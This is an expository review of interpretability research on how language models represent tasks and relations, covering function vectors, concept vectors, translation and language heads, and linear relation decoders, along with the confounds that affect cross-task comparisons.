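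Fine-tuned vectors gave the best match every time, though in Llama 2 the gain over no vector was small in the second experiment, and the original vector made the match worse. The test design probably accounts for part of the improvement, because word pairs with the same relation receive the same vector, which makes their activations more alike, and people also judge such pairs to be similar. Comparisons between different relations are more informative, such as whether the vector for "part of" is closer to the one for "member of" than to the one for "opposite". In plots of the fine-tuned vectors from GPT-J, grammatical relations formed one cluster and relations of meaning grouped by type, which is at least consistent with a human-like arrangement.

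It is unclear how far such an arrangement holds across models. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extracted vectors for four visual relations from OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models that process both images and text. Relations with similar vectors in one model tended to have less similar vectors in the other, with a correlation of −0.38 for the original vectors and −0.29 after fine-tuning. Four relations give only six pairs to compare, so the negative sign may be due to chance, but the pattern of similarities clearly differed between the two models.

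## Whether a task stays the same when its format, wording or target language changes

A cross-task effect matrix treats antonyms as one task, with a single row and column, but a prompt can ask for an antonym through examples or a written instruction, as an open question or multiple choice, and in English or French. If the model uses different parts for each, the antonym row describes only one way of asking. The difference between antonyms and capitals might then be no larger than the difference between two ways of asking for antonyms.

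### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested seven relations: antonym, synonym, translation, category (apple → fruit), cause (rain → wet), past tense and plural. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. An open-ended prompt listed five word pairs and then a query. A multiple-choice prompt contained three solved questions, each with four options marked (a) to (d), and the model had to answer with a letter. For the opposite of "spherical", the options were "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy". They ran the resulting 1,050 prompts on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5.

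They extracted function vectors much as Todd and colleagues had, but ranked the heads by their average effect over all three formats and built a separate vector for each prompt. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, where 0 means the vectors are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation gave vectors with a similarity near 0. Vectors from the same question type had a mean similarity of 0.90, even though they covered different relations. By this measure, the vector for a multiple-choice antonym question is closer to the vector for a multiple-choice plural question than to the vector for an open-ended antonym question.

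The answer letters could have caused this grouping by format, since only the multiple-choice prompts ended in one. The team therefore wrote multiple-choice prompts without letters, in which the model had to repeat the correct word, but the vectors still grouped by format.

To test whether the formats differed because each used its own heads, the team looked only at the three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that ranked in the top ten for all three formats. Among multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation, but between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts they were again nearly orthogonal. The same heads therefore carry the antonym relation in both formats but write it in different directions. This is the pattern of shared heads and separate vectors from the previous section, but within a single relation.

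Vectors that are nearly orthogonal can still have the same effect on the output. To check, the team took head activations from one format and patched them into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the largest average effect of any single head in Llama 3.1 70B, as a change in the probability of the correct answer:

| Activations from | Patched into | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 |
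| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Activations from multiple-choice prompts help the model answer open-ended ones, but there is almost no effect in the other direction. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice prompt requires the model to find the answer, such as the opposite of "spherical", and then match it to a letter, while an activation from an open-ended prompt contains nothing about letters. In a cross-task effect matrix, this would appear as a one-way effect between two tasks, although both involve the same relation.

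### Heads that track the relation across formats

The team then looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that tests whether a set of activations is organised by some property. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's output on every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts. With 1,050 prompts there are 550,725 pairs.
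3. Label each pair 1 if the two prompts share a relation and 0 if they do not.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the labels.

A head gets a high score if its outputs are more alike for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. Here is an invented example with four prompts and two heads:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
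| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Head P tracks the relation and scores 0.83. Head Q tracks the format and scores −0.49.

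A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that score highest under representational similarity analysis. Function vectors are built the same way, except that the heads are chosen by activation patching. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they still carried some information about the format.

The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, although both sets lay in similar layers:

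| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The last column is calculated from the number of heads in each model. In the top 100, the overlap is at least about three times what chance would give, so the two properties are related. But the few heads with the strongest effects are not the ones that represent the relation most consistently.

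To see whether concept vectors affect behaviour, the team built prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two examples of English-to-French translation. Left alone, the model tends to continue with French. The researchers added a vector for the first relation and measured how far the model moved back towards it. On one antonym prompt, Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty". Before the intervention, it gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which token gained most from each antonym vector:

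| Antonym vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", probably from "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector has the largest effect when its source has the same format as the test prompt. When the source has another format, the model follows that format instead, producing French or starting to write an answer letter. The concept vector promotes "sweet" in all three cases. These results come from a single query, and the team tuned the strength of the vectors on antonym prompts, so results for other relations may be less clear. Across relations and models, though, function vectors also had larger effects within a format, while concept vectors had more consistent effects across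 formats.

When the test prompts were in Spanish, concept vectors from English antonym prompts promoted the Spanish antonym. They had little effect on prompts without examples, so they could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not introduce one. Patching also gave no sign that the model relies on the heads these vectors come from, since none of them was among the five most effective heads in any of the six cross-format tests.

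Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation while the function-vector heads apply it, or that the concept-vector heads might be a backup. Their experiments do not show which explanation is correct. They also chose heads that distinguish all seven relations at once, so they could have missed a head specific to antonyms.

A map of tasks therefore depends on how the researcher chooses the attention heads. Antonyms are one task if the map uses the heads that track the relation, but they split into an open-ended version and a multiple-choice version if it uses the function vectors that trigger the behaviour. The split is more relevant to interpreting a cross-task effect matrix, because the matrix measures changes in behaviour.

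### Examples and written instructions

Even when the question format stays the same, a prompt can specify the task with examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago", or with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two on 50 of the simple tasks from earlier function-vector research. They used 12 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in versions with and without post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

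A larger model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and the team kept the five that worked best. They also needed a corrupted prompt to patch into. Shuffling the answers is enough when a prompt contains examples, but an instruction has no answers, so they replaced it with random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for a different task, each of about the same length and probability as the original. They averaged the results over the three types of replacement.

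Function vectors built from instructions raised accuracy on prompts with no examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the attention heads used to build them were mostly different from those used for examples. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, with or without post-training. Two random lists would share fewer than one head on average, so the two formats have a common core of heads.

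Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain probably came from a stronger intervention.

The team also mixed the two methods. They built vectors from heads found with instructions but activations recorded on examples, and the other way round. Both mixtures did worse than the matched vectors, but the first usually lost less accuracy. The effects of individual heads seemed to show the same asymmetry. These are the average effects in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points of probability on the correct answer:

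| Heads | Effect on prompts with examples | Effect on prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Found with examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Found with instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Davidson and colleagues compare 0.37 with 0.19. They conclude that following instructions uses attention heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the heads most important for learning from examples are less useful for following instructions.

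This comparison is between columns, and the best heads have larger effects in the first column. Within each column, the asymmetry disappears. On examples, the instruction heads have 25% of the effect of the example heads (0.37 / 1.47). On instructions, the example heads have 28% of the effect of the instruction heads (0.19 / 0.67). In the other three models the team analysed this way, the first share is 16–23% and the second is 33–50%, so the asymmetry is reversed.

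The team checked whether effects were larger overall with examples, and found that the median head has a larger effect with instructions. But most heads have almost no effect in either case, so the median is a poor guide to the size of the top 20 heads' effects. The results from the mixed vectors are harder to dismiss, although activations recorded on examples may just carry a stronger signal, whichever heads they come from. The evidence that the heads are partly separate is good, but the evidence for a one-way relationship between them is weak.

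Post-training appears to add to the machinery a model uses to follow instructions without much changing the machinery it uses to infer a task from examples. In the OLMo 2 models, which were released at each stage of training, instruction vectors became more effective after training on sample responses and again after training on human preferences. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. A map of tasks based on instruction prompts might therefore change between two versions of the same model even if a map based on examples did not.

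### A task signal that stays the same

Davidson and colleagues cannot rule out that their method missed a common representation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, reports such a representation. The team searched 13 models for attention heads whose output describes the task in words, using 17 simple tasks. They decoded each head's output into the ten words it made most likely and checked whether any were on a list of words for the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. They counted a head as a lexical task head for a prompt style if it produced a match on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

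One head in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B decodes to "cities" on country-to-capital prompts, whether the prompt contains examples or the phrase "The capital city of Japan is". On prompts about products and their makers, it decodes to "companies". The two tasks therefore share this head, but its output depends on the task.

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used examples or instructions, compared with the 20–35% overlap that Davidson and colleagues found among their top 20 heads. But a head needs only one matching word in ten on one prompt in ten to qualify. The researchers who reported the 73% figure also chose the word lists themselves, though they found comparable heads when other language models wrote the lists.

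Patching provides better evidence. The team averaged the outputs of these heads on one style of prompt, scaled them up, and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Averages from prompts with examples and from several differently worded instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts. As a control, the team inserted averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, into the same heads. These did not have the same effect, so the result depends on what the averages contain, not just on activating the heads.

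Across the 17 tasks, the lexical task heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, so for some tasks other parts of the model must carry most of the task information. Function-vector heads are an obvious candidate, because few of the top 20 were also lexical task heads. But that comparison used the same 20 heads for every task, and a separate list for each task might overlap more with the lexical task heads.

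Both findings can be right. Davidson and colleagues looked for the heads with the largest effects on the answer and found that these depend on how the prompt specifies the task. Yang and colleagues looked for heads that describe the task and found a signal that is mostly the same in both prompt styles. A model apparently represents "antonym" in more than one way at once.

How strongly a prompt activates the shared lexical task heads also varies with its wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the same antonym queries differed by up to a factor of four between wordings. Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more of these heads, and more strongly, and amplifying the heads corrected some of the wrong answers. Two prompts could therefore use the same heads and still differ greatly in accuracy. This matters for a cross-task effect matrix because a weakly activated task is presumably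 easier to disrupt.

For English-to-French translation, the word list contains only forms of "French", in English and in French, and no word for translating. The lexical task heads for this task therefore mark the output language. Some of them also appear for other translation tasks. For example, one head decodes to "French", "German" or "Spanish" depending on the target. The word lists don't establish whether the model also has a signal for translation itself.

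### Translating into different languages

English to French and English to German might be two tasks, or one task with a setting for the language. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, took function vectors from word translation into French, German or Spanish in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then added each vector to prompts without examples, using 120 English words, and checked the correct translations in ten languages. Their measure was the change in rank among all the tokens the model could produce next:

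change in rank = rank before adding the vector − rank after

A positive number means that the correct translation moved up the list. This happened for all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, although each vector came from prompts with a single target language. Of the ten most important heads for each of French, German and Spanish, eight were the same across all three languages in Gemma 2 2B, seven in Llama 3.2 3B and six in Tiny Aya.

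A correct translation can rise many places in a model's ranking of possible next tokens and still be an unlikely output. Laiyk and colleagues note that a token that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 has improved greatly but is still far from the top. For the word "password" in Llama 3.2 3B, one vector raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points, while the Chinese and Japanese translations each gained half a point or less.

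The vector may also do something broader than translation. In Gemma 2 2B, the tokens that gained most for "restaurant" included the English "eatery", and those for "spoon" included "ladle" and "shovel". The vector seems partly to promote any word with a related meaning, in which case translations would rise because they are the closest in meaning.

The team also tested whether the vector's direction is necessary for translation by removing it from the residual stream. Correct translations fell in rank across the languages, while accuracy on 11 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than three percentage points, which rules out general damage to the model. But none of those tests covers antonyms or synonyms, so the model may also use the direction for other relations between words.

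The signal to produce a word with the same or a similar meaning therefore transfers, but the choice of language transfers poorly, partly because of how the team found the heads. They compared correct French examples with examples whose French answers they had shuffled. Both prompts contain French, so a head that only marks the output as French makes no difference and gets a low score. Todd and colleagues built their French vector with the same contrast, which may be one reason it worked less well than the capital vector on prompts without examples, where nothing else indicates that the answer should be in French.

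Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, separated meaning from language by corrupting the prompt's examples in two ways. In one version, the examples were correct translations but into a mixture of other languages. Patching from the correct prompt then identified heads that carry the target language, called language heads. In the other version, the answers were unrelated sentences in the right language, and patching identified heads that carry the match in meaning, called translation heads. The experiments used whole sentences and covered 20 directions, from English into ten languages and back.

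In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads on the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For lists of equal length, this means that about 23% of each list was shared. When the team removed 1% of the heads and asked for translations out of English, the results differed by group:

- Without the language heads, the model could no longer keep to the target language and switched between languages within a sentence.
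- Without the translation heads, quality fell more gradually, and the model often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly.

For translations into English, removing the translation heads did more damage than removing the language heads, and the model kept writing English whichever group was removed. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the model writes English by default, so it needs a strong signal from the language heads only for other languages.

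They then combined vectors from different translation directions. When they used the language vectors for French with translation vectors from another language pair, the model translated into French about as well as when both came from the same direction. Wolof, which the model handles poorly, was an exception. The average outputs of the top translation head were also similar across directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. The outputs of the top language head were similar only when the target language was the same or, in a few cases, closely related. Translation into different languages thus looks like one task with a separate setting for the target language, at least in models that know the languages well.

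The way an experiment corrupts the prompt can determine which of the two parts it finds. Zhang and colleagues studied how Llama 2 7B translates single words from English to Chinese, and corrupted prompts by altering the instruction or removing the name of the target language. Lasnier and colleagues later examined the same model and found that four of Zhang's top five heads were language heads. Corrupting the language and shuffling the answers could therefore produce lists of "translation heads" with little overlap.

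### When the prompt looks like a difference between relations

Two relations look more separate than they are when their prompts differ in format, since even antonym vectors taken from different formats were nearly orthogonal. A shared format makes the relations look more alike, because the vectors encode the format as well as the relation. Todd and colleagues used much the same layout of word pairs for all their tasks, so the layout can't explain a separation between tasks in their results, but it may explain some of the sharing.

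For the same reason, a high similarity needs a baseline. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors for recognising emotions from prompts in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Their cosine similarities were 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3 8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures suggest that the task is the same in all five languages, but different relations in the same question type also reached 0.90 in the study by Opiełka and colleagues. The figures should therefore be compared with the similarity to another task in the same layout and model.

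Even when antonym and translation prompts share a layout, the antonym answers are in English and the translation answers are in French, so a difference between the two relations could come from the output language alone. Opiełka and colleagues found that in the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the output towards French almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The Spanish vectors evidently carried a general foreign-language signal along with the relation. Comparing English-to-French translation with antonyms in French would hold the output language constant.

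The most direct control is to test each relation in each format. Suppose a researcher removes the heads found on open-ended antonym prompts, then tests open-ended antonyms and multiple-choice capitals. In this invented example, those two results are the same whether format or relation is responsible, and only the other two tests can tell them apart:

| Tested on | Accuracy drop if format is responsible | Accuracy drop if relation is responsible |
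|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Capital, multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Antonym, multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Capital, open-ended | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The same design works for examples and instructions. The prompts should also start from similar accuracies, because changing the wording alone can change accuracy a lot.

Two tasks may look separate partly because their prompts differ, and how much the prompt matters depends on the measure. When the measure is similarity between function vectors, a change of question type can account for almost all of the separation. Results from removing heads are probably less sensitive to question type, because patching between formats found some of the same heads each time. They are more sensitive to a switch from examples to instructions, which replaced 13 to 16 of the top 20 heads while the relation stayed the same.

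## Using one relation's decoder on another relation

A function vector makes a model carry out a relation but leaves the model to find the answer. Other researchers have tried to write how the model finds the answer as a formula that takes its internal vector for "France" and returns the vector for "Paris". With a formula for each relation, they can apply one relation's formula to another relation's words and check whether the answers are still right.

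### A relation as a fixed offset

The simplest formula adds the same vector r every time:

vector(answer) ≈ vector(subject) + r

If the step from the vector for Greece to the vector for Athens is the same as the step from China to Beijing, then Athens − Greece + China lands near Beijing. In 2013, researchers found regularities of this kind in word2vec, an early method that gives each word one fixed vector.

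Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for such offsets in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. They prompted it for the capital of Poland and decoded the residual stream after each layer. The top word was "Poland" until the output of one feed-forward layer changed it to "Warsaw". They saved this output and used it to replace the outputs of the last six feed-forward layers while the model processed a meaningless pattern, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", but with the replacement it produced "Beijing".

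A vector recorded on a single question about Poland can produce the capital of China, but across all countries it made the correct capital the top answer only 21.3% of the time. Vectors for two other tasks gave the capitalised form of a word 53.5% of the time and the past tense of a verb 7.8% of the time. In many other cases, the right answer moved up the ranking without reaching the top. In GPT-J, only the capitalisation vector worked well. Subtracting that vector in GPT-2 Medium turned capital letters into lower case, as expected from an offset.

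Antonyms can't work this way, because adding r twice would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and then back into "hot", which is possible only if r is zero. Tasks that run in only one direction don't have this problem. Merullo and colleagues also tried pairs such as "able → unable" and saw the same switch from subject to answer as with capitals. They did not see it for relations in which several words share an answer, such as country to official language. In these extra tests they only decoded the residual stream and did not move vectors between prompts.

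An offset can also be hard to find because a word's vector contains a lot besides its meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) reused the meaning-copying heads that Feucht and other colleagues had identified in Llama 2. Each head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix. They summed these matrices for the top 80 heads and multiplied every word's vector by the result, which keeps mainly the information the heads copy. Accuracy on analogies such as the one about Athens and Beijing rose from 47% to 80%. The test is easier than it sounds, because only words from the task's own list count as possible answers.

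For spelling changes, such as "code → coding", the token-copying heads worked better than the meaning-copying ones. The offsets for "capital of" and "-ing form of" therefore seem to lie in different parts of the vector, which is a form of separation between tasks. Feucht and colleagues did not expect the method to work for opposites, for the reason given above.

### A matrix for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used a more flexible formula, the linear relation decoder:

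vector(answer) ≈ β × W × vector(subject) + b

W is a matrix, b is a fixed offset and β is a number that scales W. The subject vector comes from an early or middle layer, at the last token of the subject. The answer vector comes from the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the answer. A matrix can map a word to its opposite. For example, if "hot" is 1 and "cold" is −1 on a one-dimensional scale, multiplying by −1 turns each into the other.

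The team did not train the decoder on correct answers. Instead, they measured how the model's final vector F(s) responds to tiny changes in the subject vector s. The result is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian, J. Near a known subject s₀, the model's computation is roughly a straight line:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

In one dimension, if F(2) = 5 and the slope there is 0.5, then F(s) ≈ 0.5s + 4. Averaging the slopes over eight examples of a relation gives W, and averaging the constant terms (4 in this example) gives b. The slopes came out too small, so the team multiplied W by 2.25 in GPT-J.

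They then measured the decoder's accuracy on other subjects, using only examples the model answered correctly. They counted the decoder as right if its first token matched the model's.

A second test checked whether the decoder captures something the model uses. GPT-J says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet and Cat Stevens plays the guitar. The researchers ran the decoder backwards to find the change to Miles Davis's vector that should turn one answer into the other:

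change in subject = W⁻¹ × (vector for "guitar" − vector for "trumpet")

They added this change to the vector inside the model and counted the edit as successful if the model now answered "guitar". In practice they used an approximate inverse, because small, noisy values in W would otherwise dominate the result. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Decoder accuracy | Successful edits |
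|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to largest city | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adjective to antonym | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Country to currency | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Accuracy was above 0.60 for almost half of the dataset's 47 relations, none of which is translation. A version with an offset but no matrix did much worse. The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, and on selected relations they worked about as well as inserting the other subject's entire vector.

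The edits show that the model's answer depends on the directions the decoder finds, but not that the model computes the answer by multiplying by a matrix. Edits for currencies succeeded 98% of the time although the decoder was right only 58% of the time, so an edit can work even when the decoder describes the model's computation poorly.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of dozens of companies, yet the decoder almost never does. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model finds these answers in a more complicated way, but eight examples may be too few to fit the decoder. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear decoders on more data per relation to predict the vectors the model uses for output words directly. The answers could be read linearly from the subject vectors in the middle and late layers.

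### Applying every decoder to every relation

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, asked whether the decoders are as separate as their names suggest. Their cross-evaluation protocol applies the decoder for relation j to the subjects of relation l and measures how often it gives the correct answer for l:

F(j, l) = accuracy of decoder j on relation l

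Testing each relation's decoder on every relation, without changing the model, fills a table with decoders in the rows and tested relations in the columns. The table has the same layout as a cross-task effect matrix from an ablation experiment. However, a high value away from the diagonal means that one relation's decoder can stand in for another's, rather than that removing the parts of the model used for one task damages another task.

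Christ and colleagues compared the decoder's output with the true answer, while Hernandez and colleagues had compared it with the model's own answer. They found a similar structure in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. In the original set of 47 relations, most decoders worked best on their own relation, although several scored above 0.7 on another.

That dataset contains mostly unrelated tasks, so the team built a set of 79 relations in which several were meant to share a property. These are the groups they expected and what they found in GPT-J:

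| Expected group | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Country | city, landmark or ethnic group to its country | one block |
| Antonym | opposites of nouns, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions | one block |
| Year | year of a coronation, a birth or the start of a war | one block |
| Copying | computer chip to its maker, theorem to the mathematician it is named after | one block |
| Gender | occupation, actor or athlete to "man" or "woman" | two blocks |
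| Age | "sheep → lamb", "intern → young", a person's age at death | no block |

Within a block, decoders were largely interchangeable. Three relations link an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic to the gender the model associates with it, and each of their decoders scored around 0.65 on all three relations. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the characteristics decoder did. The decoders for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, though they scored only about 0.3. When two blocks had no property in common, such as antonyms and countries, decoders from one scored zero on the other.

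Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract coarse properties of the subject rather than encode specific relations. On this view, the decoders for "city in country" and "food from country" both find the country associated with the subject, and might be better described as a single "country of X" decoder.

Some of the expected groups did not form, which shows that a shared topic or set of answers is not enough to make decoders interchangeable. The gender relations all had the same two answers, but decoders for roles, such as occupations, did not work for named people, such as actors. The model may represent the gender it associates with "nurse" differently from the gender of a particular person. The age relations share a topic but have different kinds of answers, and none of their decoders worked on another age relation.

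### Fitting the decoders into a smaller network

If decoders repeat the same few properties, storing them all separately wastes space. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a matrix for one relation has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and 47 matrices have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with one small network that all the relations share. It reduces the subject vector to a short list of numbers, combines this with a short list for the relation, and expands the result into an answer vector. Its size depends on the lengths of those lists:

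parameters = 4,096 × (subject + relation + answer) + subject × relation × answer

A network that uses 100 numbers for the subject, 8 for the relation and 100 for the answer has 931,968 parameters. Networks with under a million parameters were more accurate than the 788-million-parameter collection, whose accuracy averaged 0.41.

That comparison favours the network, because the team trained it on the full dataset, while each separate decoder came from eight examples. The dataset contains only about 11,000 word pairs, so a network with nearly a million parameters could memorise many of them. Compression also worked well on the original 47 relations, whose decoders are mostly not interchangeable. Some of the redundancy must therefore come from something else, so the compression is only weak evidence that decoders share properties.

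In a harder test, the network had to produce a decoder for a relation it had not been trained on, given only a vector representing that relation. It beat always guessing the most common answer on 15 of 20 held-out relations from the larger dataset. It succeeded only when the training set contained a relation so similar that the two decoders were interchangeable.

Arithmetic gave a very different result. The team trained the network on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", holding out a quarter of the 50. Average accuracy on the held-out relations was 0.96. These relations form a regular series, which makes a missing member easier to work out.

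The arithmetic result also limits the claim about coarse properties. "Plus 6" and "minus 3" take the same subjects and give the same kind of answer, but the first maps 13 to 19 and the second maps it to 10. A decoder that extracted only a coarse property of 13 could not produce both answers. Linear decoders can therefore be specific to a relation, at least when a network learns them from correct answers.

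### Scores that overstate or understate sharing

Some scores away from the diagonal have nothing to do with meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter works fairly well on superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as its adjective, as with "greatest" and "great". In the copying block, a decoder can score well on any relation by reproducing part of the subject. For example, a chip's name usually contains its maker's name.

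Scoring by the first token also merges different answers. In GPT-J, the names of 962 mothers in the dataset begin with only 380 different tokens. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that when asked where 91 people studied, OLMo 3 7B, an open model, answered "University" for 54 of them. They also got a perfect score for two relations about years, but only because the model and the decoder both began their answers with a space. After they corrected this, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

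A small set of possible answers can also inflate scores. With two genders, always choosing the more common one is right at least half the time, so a score of 0.65 is less impressive than it looks. If 40% of the cities and 40% of the landmarks in a dataset were in the United States, a decoder that always answered "United States" would score 0.40 on both relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

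Christ and colleagues compared their compressed decoders with always guessing the most common answer. On word pairs held out from the 79 relations, the decoders had a mean accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for guessing. They beat guessing on 49 relations, tied on eight and did worse on 22. A cross-evaluation table needs the same comparison in every column, because a decoder that only produces the most common answer can appear to have extracted a property.

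Low scores can mislead as well. The chief-executive decoder is nearly useless on its own relation, so its failure on another relation doesn't show whether the two are separate. Whether a decoder works depends heavily on how common the facts are. In their study of training data, Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how often edits succeeded and how often subject and answer appear together in the training text. Relations tended to have nearly perfect scores once their pairs appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, and about 2,000 times for GPT-J. A relation between obscure names can therefore look isolated just because those names are rarer in the model's training text.

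Rohweder and colleagues could also predict a decoder's performance without naming its relation in the prompt. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used average slopes from other subjects of the same type (here, other countries) to estimate what the model was primed to output about France. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the answers to each relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, these rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the decoders' agreement with the model. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. Decoders apparently work best when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector before the prompt names any relation. This fits the idea that decoders read properties of the subject.

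### Swapping only the matrix

Capitals and largest cities are a good test of how coarse those properties are. Both relations go from a country to a city, so a "city of X" decoder could serve for both. But their answers overlap, which would make it hard to tell such a decoder from one specific to capitals. The two relations share 18 countries in the original dataset, and in nine of them the capital is also the largest city. An accurate capital decoder would also give the correct largest city for those nine.

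Rohweder and colleagues therefore used 22 countries where the two cities differ, such as Australia and Turkey. OLMo 3 7B answered both questions correctly for all of them. The team then split each decoder into its matrix and its offset, and combined the offset from one relation with the matrix from another. They did the same for two relations about athletes. The table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that supplied the offset:

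| Offset from | Subjects | Own matrix | Matrix of the paired relation | Currency matrix | No matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | – | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | – | 6 |

The capital decoder produced as many correct capitals with the largest-city matrix as with its own. The offset alone produced none, so it doesn't contain the answers. It seems to determine which of a country's cities the decoder outputs, while the matrix supplies information about the country. With the currency matrix, the decoder produced only about half as many correct answers, so the matrices are not fully interchangeable.

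This suggests a more precise version of Christ and colleagues' conclusion, in which the matrix may extract a coarse property that several relations share, while the offset makes the decoder specific to one of them. Cross-evaluation transfers the matrix and offset together, so it can't separate their roles. If the capital decoder outputs "Canberra" when the task is to name Australia's largest city, cross-evaluation counts the answer as wrong, even if the two relations could use the same matrix.

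The evidence comes from few cases. Even with their own matrices, the decoders were right for only 12 of the 22 countries, and the researchers chose the strength of the matrix using some of the same subjects. Swapping decoders between the person-to-mother and person-to-father relations would be a better test, since both relations have the same subjects and give a person's name. But the decoders for those relations matched the model's output only 7% of the time, too rarely for a swap to show anything.

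### From a shared decoder to shared machinery

Researchers fit a decoder to approximate, in one step, everything the model computes between the subject's vector and the final layer, including the work of many attention heads and feed-forward layers. Suppose one group of heads reads the gender associated with an occupation and another group reads the gender associated with a university degree. If both read the same direction in the subject's vector, a single decoder could fit both relations even though the model uses separate parts for them. Interchangeable decoders are therefore evidence that the model represents a property similarly in different subjects, but they don't show that the same components retrieve it.

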